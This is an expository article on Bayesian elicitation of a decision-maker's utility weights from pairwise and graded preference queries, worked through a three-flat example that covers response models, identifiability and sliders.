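# Learning a decision-maker's utility function from pairwise and graded preference queries under Bayesian uncertainty

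## The decision problem and the unknown weights

Preference elicitation means asking people questions to learn what they want, usually so that an adviser or a computer program can recommend a choice. In the Bayesian form, a program asks a person which of two options is better, and perhaps how much better. It treats the answers as fallible evidence, keeps a probability distribution over the preferences the person might have, and recommends the option with the highest expected utility under that distribution. Researchers have developed such methods for medical decisions and product search, among other uses. AI developers apply a related method when they use human judgements to train reward models, which are functions that score an AI system's outputs.

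### Options, criteria and utility

The decision-maker is the person whose preferences the program is learning. Options are the alternatives open to that person, such as flats, cars or treatments. They differ on several criteria, and each option has a score on each criterion, with a higher score for a better level. A utility function gives every option a single number, again higher for better. The simplest useful one is a weighted sum:

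$$u(x; w) = \sum_k w_k x_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the score of option $x$ on criterion $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that criterion. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, give the example of a car buyer with separate weights for fuel economy, engine size and colour. Anyone can look up a car's fuel economy, but the program has to find out how much it matters to this buyer.

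Suppose someone is choosing between three flats, each scored from 0 to 10 for quiet and for a short commute. Flat A scores (9, 2), flat B scores (2, 9) and flat C scores (6, 6). Call the weight on quiet $w_1$ and the weight on a short commute $1 - w_1$. For simplicity, let $w_1$ be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, with probability one third each. The utility of A is then $9w_1 + 2(1 - w_1) = 2 + 7w_1$, that of B is $9 - 7w_1$, and that of C is 6 whatever the weight.

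| Weight on quiet | Probability | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1/3 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 1/3 | 7.6 | 3.4 | 6 |

If $w_1$ could take any value between 0 and 1, flat B would be best below 3/7 (about 0.43), flat A above 4/7 (about 0.57), and flat C in the narrow band between. The recommendation therefore depends only on where $w_1$ lies relative to these two thresholds.

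### What the weighted sum assumes

The conditions for adding up scores in this way come from Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 decision analysis textbook. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) restate two of them in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*. Mutual preferential independence means that if two options differ only on some criteria, the decision-maker's ranking of them does not depend on the levels of the other criteria. Difference independence means that the value of a change on one criterion does not depend on the levels of the others. For example, going from 4 to 6 on quiet must be worth as much in a flat with a bad commute as in a flat with a good one.

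Someone who would work from home if the commute were long breaks the second condition, because they need quiet more in a remote flat than in a central one. The sum also lets strengths elsewhere make up for any weakness, so it cannot rule out a flat just because it is too noisy to sleep in. Finally, the scores must measure value, not just quantity. Sun and colleagues handled this for rent by asking for a monthly figure between €1,500 and €600 such that a drop from €1,500 to that figure was worth as much as a further drop to €600.

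An analyst can test the assumption that utility is additive. Sun and colleagues had each participant adjust two apartments until they were equally good, then raised a third attribute from its worst to its best level in both. They asked whether the two were still equally good, as they should be if utility is additive.

The evidence outside such tests is mixed. Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, noted that earlier attempts to find simple additive structure in databases of patients' utilities had mostly failed. They proposed summing over small groups of criteria, with interactions allowed within each group. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, fitted models to people's choices between rental homes and between films, and found that only 40% of participants used graded weights and added up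 all the attributes. The others took shortcuts, but a common one was to look at a single attribute, which is equivalent to a weighted sum with all the weight on that attribute. The 40% figure therefore understates how often a weighted sum predicts what people choose.

An additive utility function is convenient for the Bayesian method but not required. Viappiani and Boutilier also allow products, sums of logarithms and other forms, as long as the form is known in advance and only its parameters are uncertain.

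### Why the decision-maker cannot just state the weights

The shortcut of asking people to rate the importance of quiet out of 100 is unreliable because a weight is an exchange rate between two scales, and it changes when the scales change. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility*, give an example with rent and distance from work. A tenant values a rent cut from $300 to $280 exactly as much as a move from 15 miles to 5. If the rent cut covers 10 points of a 100-point rent scale and the move covers 50 points of the distance scale, rent must have five times the weight of distance. If the distance scale is redrawn so that 15 and 5 miles are its end points, the same move covers 100 points and rent must have ten times the weight, even though the tenant's preferences have not changed.

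People rarely adjust an attribute's weight correctly when its range changes. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, 20 students weighted the attributes of apartments and of sites for a gas plant, then did so again after the range of one attribute had changed. Although the students were instructed to take ranges into account, only 19 of the 40 revised weights moved in the right direction, and one was correct. A second experiment used cars with just two attributes. Mileage had a weight of 0.667, and then every car's mileage doubled, doubling its range, which should raise the weight to 0.8. The experimenters asked 34 students whether the weight should change, and 24 said no.

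Later work found the same insensitivity to ranges to varying degrees. Keeney called it "the most common critical mistake". Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjusted their weights somewhat to the range, but less than the theory requires. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found that people made no adjustment when they rated importance directly. Baron (2000), in *Measuring value tradeoffs*, connects this with a broader habit of comparing two goods without considering how much of each is at stake. People readily say that health matters more than money, but in a car safety study he cites, they would pay only 20% more for a risk reduction three times as large.

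Fischer's participants came closer to the right answer when the questions asked them to compare a full step on one attribute with a full step on another, or to adjust one step until the two were equal. The wording of such questions still affects the weights. Sun and colleagues had 336 people trade off rent, commute and distance to the shops by adjusting one attribute until two apartments were equally good. The middle attribute got an average weight of 0.272 when the questions used each person's most important attribute as the yardstick, and 0.331 when they used the same person's least important attribute.

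People do have some insight into their own priorities. Morris and colleagues had participants make 100 choices among options with nine attributes, then asked how much weight they had put on each attribute. Stated weights and the weights that best fitted the choices correlated at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* (Cash and Oppenheimer, 2024) reports lower average correlations for choices between schools, from 0.34 to 0.54 across four studies. Measurement noise explains some of the shortfall from a perfect correlation, since simulated respondents with perfect self-knowledge reached only 0.79 in the first study, where real ones reached 0.52. Still, the stated and fitted weights implied different choices of school in 16 to 21% of decisions.

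The two papers also measure different things. Morris and colleagues correlated across attributes within each person, so a person could score well by distinguishing the attributes that mattered from those that did not. Cash and Oppenheimer correlated across people, one attribute at a time, which tests whether people who report an unusually heavy weight actually have one. Together, the results suggest that people know roughly which criteria they care about but are much less reliable about how much they care about each.

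How much an error in the weights matters depends on the options. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, the wrong weights changed the top option in only 3 of 40 cases. With the three flats, confusing a weight of 0.65 with 0.95 is harmless because A wins at both, but confusing 0.45 with 0.60 changes the choice from C to A. So a program needs to learn about the weights without asking for numbers, and to keep track of how uncertain they still are.

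### From long interviews to a distribution over utilities

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone showed how to place items on a numerical scale using only judgements about pairs of them. Decision analysis developed separately, out of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility in the 1940s. Analysts typically asked whether a person would prefer a given outcome for certain or a lottery between the best outcome and the worst. They varied the odds until the person had no preference, then derived the utility from those odds. This was slow. Chajewska and Koller report that in prenatal testing an interviewer got through about 10 outcomes an hour, and the problem had 66 outcomes even after simplification. Clinicians often used one "universal" utility function for everybody instead, which is why all women over 35 were given the same advice to take the test. In *Making Rational Decisions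 using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) treated a patient's utilities as random variables instead of trying to measure them exactly. The distribution could come from a database of earlier patients, and they asked only the questions that were relevant to the decision.

### Bayes' rule and the query loop

A program that works this way starts from a prior, $p(w)$, which is its probability for each candidate set of weights before any questions. It also needs a likelihood, $p(a \mid w)$: the probability that a decision-maker with weights $w$ would give answer $a$ to the question. The likelihood comes from a response model, an assumption about how people answer. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of each candidate after the answer:

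$$p(w \mid a) = \frac{p(a \mid w)\, p(w)}{\sum_{w'} p(a \mid w')\, p(w')}$$

The update multiplies each candidate's prior probability by the probability of the answer under that candidate, then divides each product by their sum so that the results add up to 1. If the weights can take any value in a range, an integral replaces the sum. In the flats example, the three weights start out equally probable. If someone with a weight of 0.8 on quiet would give a particular answer four times as often as someone with a weight of 0.2, then after that answer 0.8 is four times as probable as 0.2.

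The posterior then serves as the prior for the next question. Most systems share the loop that Viappiani and Boutilier describe, in which the program asks a query, observes the response, updates its belief, and repeats until some stopping condition holds. It then recommends the best option under its current belief. Chajewska and colleagues compute the best recommendation at the start of every round, so the program has one ready whenever the person wants to stop.

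Recent work uses the same loop with different components. *QUIVER* (2026) applies it to optimisation problems in which finding out an option's scores also uses resources, so in each round the program chooses between asking the decision-maker another question and evaluating another option. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) simulates a person who answers according to one response model, while the program updates with a model that may or may not be the same. With real people, nobody can be sure that the two models match.

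### A distribution or a set

Some systems use no probabilities and instead keep the set of all weights that no answer has yet ruled out. If the decision-maker prefers A to B, the system removes every $w$ with $u(A; w) < u(B; w)$. When utility is a weighted sum, this cuts the space of weights along a hyperplane. Viappiani and Boutilier develop both this approach and the Bayesian one without choosing between them. The set needs no prior, is easy to update, and supports worst-case guarantees, usually through minimax regret. A distribution can incorporate what earlier decision-makers wanted and separate likely weights from barely possible ones, but it requires a prior and heavier computation.

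The larger difference is what happens after a mistaken answer. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026), a current set-based method, assumes that one true utility function exists and that no answer contains an error. For example, a person choosing a flat might have a weight of 0.2 on quiet but pick A over B by mistake. The method then removes 0.2, the true value, from the set of possible weights and keeps 0.5 and 0.8. If the person next correctly picks B over C, that answer rules out 0.5 and 0.8 and leaves the set empty. With a distribution, the mistake would have made 0.2 less probable, and the second answer would have raised its probability again.

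Such collapses do occur with real answers, though rarely when people answer only a few questions. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) built sets of weights for 80 people from at most four comparisons of language model outputs per person. Two of the 80 people ended with an empty set. The study used 180 comparisons in total, little more than two per person, which left few chances for a contradiction. The low count is therefore weak evidence of how often people err over a longer series.

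Since slips are normal, the distribution seems the better default. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) lets the program stop once the posterior probability of a large loss is small enough, but cautions that this probability is only as reliable as the match between the priors and how weights and errors really arise. An empty set shows that something has gone wrong, but a posterior cannot become empty as long as every answer has some probability under every candidate weight. A person whose answers fit none of the candidates will therefore still get a recommendation, sometimes with high confidence.

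## What a pairwise answer says about the weights

A pairwise query asks which of two options is better. If the answer "A over B" is correct and utility is a weighted sum, then

$$u(A; w) - u(B; w) = \sum_k w_k (a_k - b_k) \ge 0$$

where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the scores of A and B on criterion $k$. The weights that make this sum exactly zero form the hyperplane along which set-based methods cut the space of weights. Since the weights add up to 1, it is a single point when there are two criteria and a line when there are three. The two sides of the cut need not be equally large.

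Flat A beats flat B by 7 points on quiet and loses by 7 on the commute. If $w_1$ is the weight on quiet and the two weights sum to 1, A's weighted advantage is $14w_1 - 7$, so A is better than B when $w_1$ is above 0.5. The preference between A and C switches at $w_1 = 4/7$, and the preference between B and C switches at $w_1 = 3/7$. Someone who correctly says they prefer A to B has ruled out B as their best flat, but C is still best for them if $w_1$ is between 0.5 and 4/7.

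If A is at least as good as B on every criterion, the answer "A over B" rules out no weights, because the weighted sum of the score differences, A minus B, is nonnegative for all possible weights.

An error-free response model can also serve as the likelihood in Bayes' rule, with the answer having probability 1 on one side of the cut and 0 on the other. As with the set-based methods, one mistaken answer can then exclude the true weights for good, because no later answer can raise a probability of zero. Guo and Sanner (2010), in *Real-time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries*, classify noise-free methods as non-robust for this reason. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, show that if the person also gives the opposite answer to the same question, the denominator in Bayes'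 rule becomes zero and there is no posterior. A probability distribution over the weights therefore protects against mistakes only if the response model gives wrong answers some probability.

### Constant error

The simplest remedy is to assume that the person picks the worse option with the same small probability $\beta$ for every pair, and picks at random if the options are equally good. With $\beta = 0.1$, a person with a weight of 0.2 would choose A over B 10% of the time, and one with a weight of 0.8 would do so 90% of the time.

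The constant-error model is a reasonable description of a slipped finger or a moment of inattention, but it is less plausible for hesitation between close options. Flat C is better than flat A by only half a point at a weight of 0.5, and by 2.6 points at a weight of 0.2. Under the model, the person is equally likely to choose the worse flat in either case.

The model also gives odd results when a question offers more than two options. If the weight is 0.8, A is best, C second and B last. When only B and C are offered, the person picks C nine times as often as B. When A is offered too, B and C are both "wrong" answers, each with a probability of 0.1. This violates Luce's choice axiom, which requires the relative probability of choosing two options to stay the same when other options are added or removed. Viappiani and Boutilier list the axiom among the reasonable requirements for a response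 model, but note that it is controversial.

### Probit and logistic models from noisy utilities

The other two standard models make errors more likely when options are close. Both start from a random utility. The person perceives each option's utility with a disturbance added, $\tilde u(x) = u(x; w) + \eta_x$, and picks the option with the higher perceived utility. They choose A over B when $\eta_B - \eta_A$ is smaller than the true difference $\Delta = u(A; w) - u(B; w)$. Hence

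$$P(A \text{ over } B \mid w) = F(\Delta)$$

where $F$ is the cumulative distribution function of $\eta_B - \eta_A$, meaning the probability that this quantity falls below a given value. The choice of a distribution for the disturbances determines the response model.

Thurstone's 1927 model uses normal disturbances. If they are independent and each has standard deviation $s$, their difference is normal with standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{2}\,s$. This gives the probit model, $P(A \text{ over } B \mid w) = \Phi(\Delta/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

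The logistic model uses a Gumbel distribution instead, also called the type I extreme value distribution. Its cumulative distribution function is $\exp(-e^{-\gamma\eta})$, and a larger $\gamma$ means smaller disturbances. To find the probability of choosing A, fix A's disturbance at $\eta$. Then A wins if B's disturbance is below $\eta + \Delta$, which has probability $\exp(-e^{-\gamma(\eta + \Delta)})$. Averaging over $\eta$, with the substitution $t = e^{-\gamma\eta}$, gives

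$$P(A \text{ over } B \mid w) = \int_0^\infty e^{-t}\, e^{-t e^{-\gamma\Delta}}\, dt = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma\Delta}}$$

For a choice from a larger set $S$, the probability of choosing $x$ is $e^{\gamma u(x;w)}$ divided by the sum of the same expression over all options in $S$. The formula stays simple partly because the largest of several Gumbel variables is also a Gumbel variable. *Probabilistic Choice Models* (Heckman, 2023) lists this property along with the logistic distribution of their differences. The pairwise version is the Bradley-Terry model, and economists call the general version conditional or multinomial logit.

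The parameter $\gamma$ is the answer precision. When two options differ in utility by $1/\gamma$, the person answers wrongly about 27% of the time, and when they differ by $5/\gamma$, less than 1% of the time. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, the model approaches error-free answers, with ties broken at random. At $\gamma = 0$, every answer is a coin flip. At $\gamma = 1$, the person wrongly chooses A over C 38% of the time when C is half a point better, and 7% of the time when C is 2.6 points better.

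For most questions, the probit and logistic models are hard to tell apart. Lecture slides from EPFL give the variance of each Gumbel disturbance as $\pi^2/6\gamma^2$. With $\gamma = 1$, the difference between two disturbances therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.81. For a one-point difference, a probit model with $\sigma = 1.81$ gives an error rate of 29%, against 27% for the logistic. The models diverge in the tails. For a seven-point difference, the logistic model predicts a mistake about once in 1,100 answers, and this probit model about once in 17,500. A program that uses the probit model will therefore react much more strongly to a single careless answer about two very unequal options.

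The logistic formula can also be derived without assumptions about disturbances. Breitmoser (2018), in *The axiomatic foundation of logit*, derives it from choice probabilities that satisfy Luce's axiom and do not change when every utility shifts by the same amount or when the options are relabeled. This makes the formula less arbitrary, but its justification then depends on the axiom, which real choices can violate when the surrounding options affect how people compare two alternatives. Conversely, *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* credits McFadden with proving in 1974 that logit choice probabilities imply extreme-value disturbances.

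*Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) also describes the disturbance differently, as the part of utility that the researcher does not know. Someone may choose flat A for its view of the park, which the scores leave out. The program has to treat that answer as a mistake even though it isn't one. Repeating the question tends to average out momentary confusion, but not the effect of the view.

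### The answer "A over B"

Suppose the person choosing between the flats says that A is better than B, and their answers follow the logistic model with $\gamma = 1$. The utility difference $14w_1 - 7$ is −4.2, 0 and 4.2 under the three candidate weights, so the probabilities of this answer are 0.015, 0.5 and 0.985. Multiplying each by the weight's prior probability of 1/3 and dividing by the sum of the products gives posterior probabilities of 0.010, 0.333 and 0.657.

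The other response models lead to similar results for this one question:

| Response model | Probability of "A over B" at weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | Posterior for weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free, ties at random | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.333, 0.667 |
| Constant error, β = 0.1 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.067, 0.333, 0.600 |
| Probit, σ = 1.81 | 0.010, 0.5, 0.990 | 0.007, 0.333, 0.660 |
| Logistic, γ = 1 | 0.015, 0.5, 0.985 | 0.010, 0.333, 0.657 |

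The weight of 0.5 keeps its probability of one third in every row. The two flats are equally good under that weight, so the answer had a probability of 0.5, which is also its average probability across the three candidates. An answer raises the probability of weights that made it more likely than average and lowers the probability of weights that made it less likely.

The difference between zero and 0.010 matters if the answer was a mistake. Suppose the true weight is 0.2 and the person next says, correctly, that B is better than C. The logistic model gives this answer probabilities of 0.832, 0.378 and 0.069 under the three weights, so the posterior becomes 0.046, 0.701 and 0.253. The probability of the true weight has risen a little, but the program now favours 0.5, because neither answer is very unlikely under that weight. Recovering from a confident mistake takes several more answers,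 and it takes longer when the assumed $\gamma$ is larger.

### "About equal"

A person who finds two flats equally good cannot truthfully answer a strict pairwise query. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with a household robot that can reach for a plate at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. If the robot asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, a correct answer would halve the range of speeds the user might prefer, but few people could tell the two apart.

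One solution is to offer a third answer, "about equal", and model it with a tolerance band. Luce proposed in 1956 that a person states a preference only when the utilities differ by more than a just noticeable difference, $\tau$. The answer "about equal" then means $|u(A; w) - u(B; w)| \le \tau$. Two parallel hyperplanes replace the single cut, and the weights consistent with this answer lie in the strip between them.

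For the flats with $\tau = 1$, "about equal" for A and B means that $14w_1 - 7$ lies between −1 and 1, so $w_1$ lies between 3/7 and 4/7. Flat C is best in exactly this range. If the tolerance is right, the answer therefore implies that the person's best flat is C, even though the question compared only A and B.

Indifference of this kind is not transitive. With a weight of 0.6 on quiet, the utilities of A, C and B are 6.2, 6 and 4.8. If the tolerance is 1.3, the person cannot distinguish C from either of the others but still prefers A to B. These three answers would contradict each other if a program treated "about equal" as exact equality.

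A band with sharp edges has the same flaw as an error-free cut, since it gives some answers a probability of zero. The two ideas combine easily. Let the person choose A only if its perceived utility exceeds B's by more than $\tau$, with Gumbel disturbances as before. Then

$$P(A \text{ over } B \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma(\Delta - \tau)}}$$

The probability of "B over A" has the same form with $-\Delta$ in place of $\Delta$, and the remaining probability goes to "about equal". *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) uses a minimum perceivable difference as the threshold and notes that setting it to zero restores the ordinary pairwise model. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\tau = 1$, a person with a weight of 0.5, who values A and B equally, answers "about equal" 46% of the time, compared with 3% for a person with a weight of 0.2 or 0.8. Starting from equal priors, that answer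 moves the posterior probabilities of the weights 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 to 0.064, 0.873 and 0.064. It is therefore more informative about the weight of 0.5 than any strict answer to the same question.

Guo and Sanner tested whether the exact form of the indifference model matters. Their program used an indifference band of 10 utility points, with some Gaussian noise in each attribute's contribution. Their simulated users instead answered "about equal" with probability $e^{-|\Delta|}$, and otherwise chose by the Bradley-Terry model with a precision of 1. Despite the mismatch, the recommendations kept improving with further questions under the best method of choosing questions. However, the test was mild. In one version the weights came from a uniform distribution between 1 and 100, so two weights differed by 33 on average. With a precision of 1, a difference of 5 already brings the error rate below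 1%, so most simulated answers must have been correct.

Sliders and ordered categories such as "slightly better" extend the same idea to more than three possible answers.

### What comparisons cannot identify

All these models depend on the weights only through utility differences, so adding the same constant to every option's utility changes no answer probability, as Heiss points out for random utility models in general. Comparisons can show that a person prefers flat A to flat B, but not whether either flat is worth moving for. If the person might stay put, the program has to include the current home as a fourth option.

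Pairwise answers also don't determine the overall size of the weights. The logistic formula contains only the product $\gamma u(x; w) = \sum_k \gamma w_k x_k$, so doubling all the weights and halving $\gamma$ leaves every probability unchanged. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, explains that analysts therefore usually fix the scale parameter at 1 and estimate the coefficients. If this gives coefficients of 1.6 for quiet and 0.4 for the commute, the person could have weights of 1.6 and 0.4 and a precision of 1, or weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and a precision of 2. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 selects the second description, but this is a convention and does not reveal how strongly the person feels about flats in general. For the same reason, larger coefficients for one person than for another may mean stronger preferences or just more consistent answers.

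This change of scale leaves the ratio between the weights unchanged, and with a weighted sum the program needs only that ratio to rank the options. But $\gamma$ still affects how fast the program learns. If it assumed $\gamma = 0.1$ in the flats example, the answer "A over B" would give a posterior of 0.264, 0.333 and 0.402 instead of 0.010, 0.333 and 0.657. The right value of $\gamma$ also depends on the units of the scores. Switching from a 10-point to a 100-point scale multiplies every utility difference by ten, so $\gamma$ must be divided by ten to describe the same person.

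With error-free answers, even less is identifiable in general. Benavoli and Azzimonti note that any increasing transformation of a utility function represents the same strict preferences, so such answers reveal the order of the options but not the distances between their utilities. Assuming that utility is a weighted sum restores some information about distances, because it fixes the form of the function. The probit and logistic models add more by linking the size of a utility difference to the frequency of errors, but this extra information is only as reliable as the assumed link.

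### Predicting rankings and estimating weights

*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) examines how much a program can learn from a long series of comparisons when utility is a weighted sum. It distinguishes the goal of predicting which of two new options has the higher true utility for the person from the goal of estimating the weights. It also separates passive learning, in which the pairs come from a source the program doesn't control, from active learning, in which the program constructs each pair.

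If nobody makes mistakes, a passive learner needs at most on the order of $(m + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ answers, where $m$ is the number of criteria, to predict all but a share $\varepsilon$ of new comparisons correctly with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Noise removes this guarantee. If the source supplies only nearly tied pairs, answers under the probit and logistic models are close to coin flips, and Ge and colleagues prove that the number needed can grow exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$. They recover an efficient guarantee for both models when the pairs are spread out enough that near-ties are not too common. The negative result is less serious for recommendations, because a misranked near-tie counts as a full error in it, while a person who gets the slightly worse of two almost equal flats loses almost nothing.

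Estimating the weights passively can be impossible even without noise. The proof uses a source of pairs in which one option is always better on every criterion. That option wins under all weights, so the answers carry no information about the weights and no algorithm can do better than guessing.

Noise in the answers can help here, which is perhaps the most surprising result in the paper. Suppose a fourth flat, D, scores (5, 1), which is worse than A on both criteria. A's advantage is $4w_1 + (1 - w_1) = 1 + 3w_1$. Under the logistic model with $\gamma = 1$, a person with a weight of 0.2 on quiet would wrongly choose D 17% of the time, and a person with a weight of 0.8 only 3% of the time. A program could work out the weight if it could observe the error rate. More generally, Ge and colleagues extend an earlier result by Zhu and colleagues for the Bradley-Terry model. After $n$ answers, the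 error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{(m + \log(1/\delta))/n}$, provided the pairs differ from one another in enough directions.

It would be unwise to infer a real person's weights from comparisons in which one option is worse in every respect. Someone who picks the worse flat has probably misread the question, and how often people misread questions need not depend on how much they value quiet. The information in such answers comes entirely from the assumed form of the noise. Comparisons that involve a real trade-off still locate the weights if that form is somewhat wrong, because which option the person prefers is also informative.

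Active learning removes the obstacle by letting the program choose where each question divides the weight space. With error-free answers, Ge and colleagues' algorithm runs a binary search along each dimension of that space and needs on the order of $m \log(\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon)$ questions to get within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the true weights. With two criteria, each question halves the interval that contains $w_1$, so seven questions shrink its width from 1 to less than 0.01. For example, to test whether $w_1$ is above 0.25, the program can ask whether three more points of quiet are worth more than one more point of commute.

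Locating the weight to within 0.01 requires questions about invented options, because comparisons among the three real flats can split the range of possible weights only at 3/7, 1/2 and 4/7. The recommendation does not need that accuracy, since error-free comparisons of A with C and B with C would be enough to identify the best flat.

When answers contain errors, the algorithm asks each question many times and follows the majority. A nearly even vote indicates that the true weights are close to the cut. For logistic noise, the total number of questions is polynomial in the number of criteria and the required accuracy, but can be large. The main factor in the bound is $1/(p_0 - 1/2)^2$, where $p_0$ is the probability of a correct answer when the utility difference is $\varepsilon/\sqrt{m-1}$. For two criteria scored from 0 to 1, a standard logistic model and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that factor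 is about 1,600. With answers as precise as those in the flats example, it falls to about 19.

The guarantee also assumes that the errors in repeated answers are independent. A person who hears the same question 19 times will remember their first answer, so the later answers add little evidence. A Bayesian program can instead ask different questions and combine the answers, using the probability of each answer under every candidate weight.

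## What a graded answer adds

Someone who prefers flat A to flat B gives the same pairwise answer whether A is a little better or far better. A graded answer also indicates how much better A is. The person may pick an ordered category such as "slightly better" or "much better", move a slider between the two options, or adjust one score until the options are equally good. Each format needs its own response model.

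### Ordered categories

The usual model for ordered categories divides the range of utility differences into intervals. The person perceives the difference $\Delta = u(A; w) - u(B; w)$ with logistic noise and picks the category whose interval contains the perceived value. The boundaries between the intervals are the cutpoints, $c_1 < c_2 < \dots < c_{J-1}$ for $J$ categories. With $c_0 = -\infty$ and $c_J = \infty$, the likelihood is

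$$P(\text{category } j \mid w) = F(\gamma(c_j - \Delta)) - F(\gamma(c_{j-1} - \Delta)), \qquad F(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Statisticians call this the ordered logit model. A single cutpoint at zero gives the ordinary pairwise model, and cutpoints at $-\tau$ and $\tau$ give the model with an "about equal" band.

Suppose the person comparing flats A and B can say that either one is slightly or much better. Let the cutpoints be −2, 0 and 2 points and the answer precision $\gamma$ be 1. Then "A much better" has probability $F(\Delta - 2)$, and "A slightly better" has probability $F(\Delta) - F(\Delta - 2)$. The utility difference $\Delta$ is −4.2, 0 and 4.2 points under the three candidate weights.

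| Answer | Probability at weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | Posterior for weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | Expected utility of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A much better" | 0.002, 0.119, 0.900 | 0.002, 0.117, 0.881 | 7.35, 3.65, 6 |
| "A slightly better" | 0.013, 0.381, 0.085 | 0.027, 0.796, 0.178 | 5.82, 5.18, 6 |
| "A over B", no grade | 0.015, 0.500, 0.985 | 0.010, 0.333, 0.657 | 6.86, 4.14, 6 |

If the user answers "A much better", the program recommends A. If the answer is "A slightly better", it recommends C, which was not one of the two flats in the question. Someone who sees little difference between a quiet flat and a well-connected one probably cares about both qualities, and C does well on both. An ungraded answer to the same question could never lead to C, because it favours whichever flat the user chose.

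The average gain is still small. The person gives one of the two "slightly" answers about 32% of the time, and switching to C then adds 0.18 points of expected utility. Over all possible answers, the grade raises the expected utility of the recommended flat from 6.86 to 6.92.

### Sliders

A slider has many more positions than a list of categories, so a separate cutpoint for each pair of neighbouring positions would be hard to learn. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, space the positions evenly instead. In their model, a person who made no errors would put the slider at

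$$\psi = \frac{u(A; w) - u(B; w)}{\alpha\, \delta(w)}$$

limited to the range from −1 (strongly prefer B) to 1 (strongly prefer A). Here $\delta(w)$ is the largest utility difference between any two available options for a person with weights $w$. The saturation level $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that largest difference at which the person pushes the slider all the way. Someone with $\alpha = 0.25$ uses the end of the scale freely, while someone with $\alpha = 1$ saves it for the most extreme comparison. The program does not know $\alpha$, so it learns a joint distribution over $\alpha$ and the weights.

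Real answers also contain noise, and a slider has a step size $\varepsilon$. The model adds a normal disturbance with standard deviation $s$ to $\psi$ and rounds the result to the nearest position. For positions $\mu$ strictly between the ends, this gives

$$P(\mu \mid w, \alpha) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu + \varepsilon/2 - \psi}{s}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - \varepsilon/2 - \psi}{s}\right)$$

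and each end position takes the rest of the probability on its side. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ there are 21 positions. With $\varepsilon = 1$ there are only three, which amounts to a pairwise query with an "about equal" option.

For flats A and B with $\alpha = 1$, the error-free positions are −1, 0 and 1 under the three weights. If $s = 0.35$ and the person puts the slider at 0.3, the weights' posterior probabilities are 0.001, 0.834 and 0.165. These are close to the probabilities after the answer "A slightly better" and lead to the same recommendation.

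Because $\psi$ is a ratio of two utility differences, doubling all the weights does not change it. The slider therefore measures strength of preference relative to the other options. When there are few options, a smaller utility difference can move the slider further than a larger one. At a weight of 0.5, flat C is better than flat A by only half a point, but this is the largest difference between any two of the three flats, so the model predicts that this person will push the slider all the way to C. At a weight of 0.2, C is better than A by 2.6 points, but the largest difference is 4.2, so the predicted position is only 62% of the way to C. A larger and more varied set of options makes such reversals less likely.

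### Adjusting one score until two options are equal

In the third format, the person changes one score of option B until B is exactly as good as A. If $k$ is the adjusted criterion and $d$ the change, the two options are equal when $\sum_j w_j (a_j - b_j) = w_k d$. *QUIVER* therefore models the reported adjustment as a normal variable with mean

$$\frac{\sum_j w_j (a_j - b_j)}{w_k}$$

and a fixed standard deviation, with a small lower limit on the denominator to avoid dividing by almost zero.

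The program describes an invented flat that scores (5, 6), one point worse than C on quiet, and asks which commute score would make it as good as C. The required increase is $w_1/(1 - w_1)$, which is 0.25, 1 or 4 points under the three candidate weights, so the answer should be 6.25, 7 or 10. Without noise, one answer would give the weight exactly, even if $w_1$ could take any value. If the noise has a standard deviation of one point, a reported increase of 1.5 points gives the three weights posterior probabilities of 0.331, 0.638 and 0.032.

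The person must be able to answer the question. If the program asked how far flat B's commute score must rise for B to be as good as A, someone with a weight of 0.8 on quiet would need a rise of 21 points, which is impossible on a 10-point scale. *QUIVER* avoids this problem in simulation by treating the adjustment as an abstract exchange rate, but a real questionnaire needs pairs with differences small enough for the adjustment to fit on the scale.

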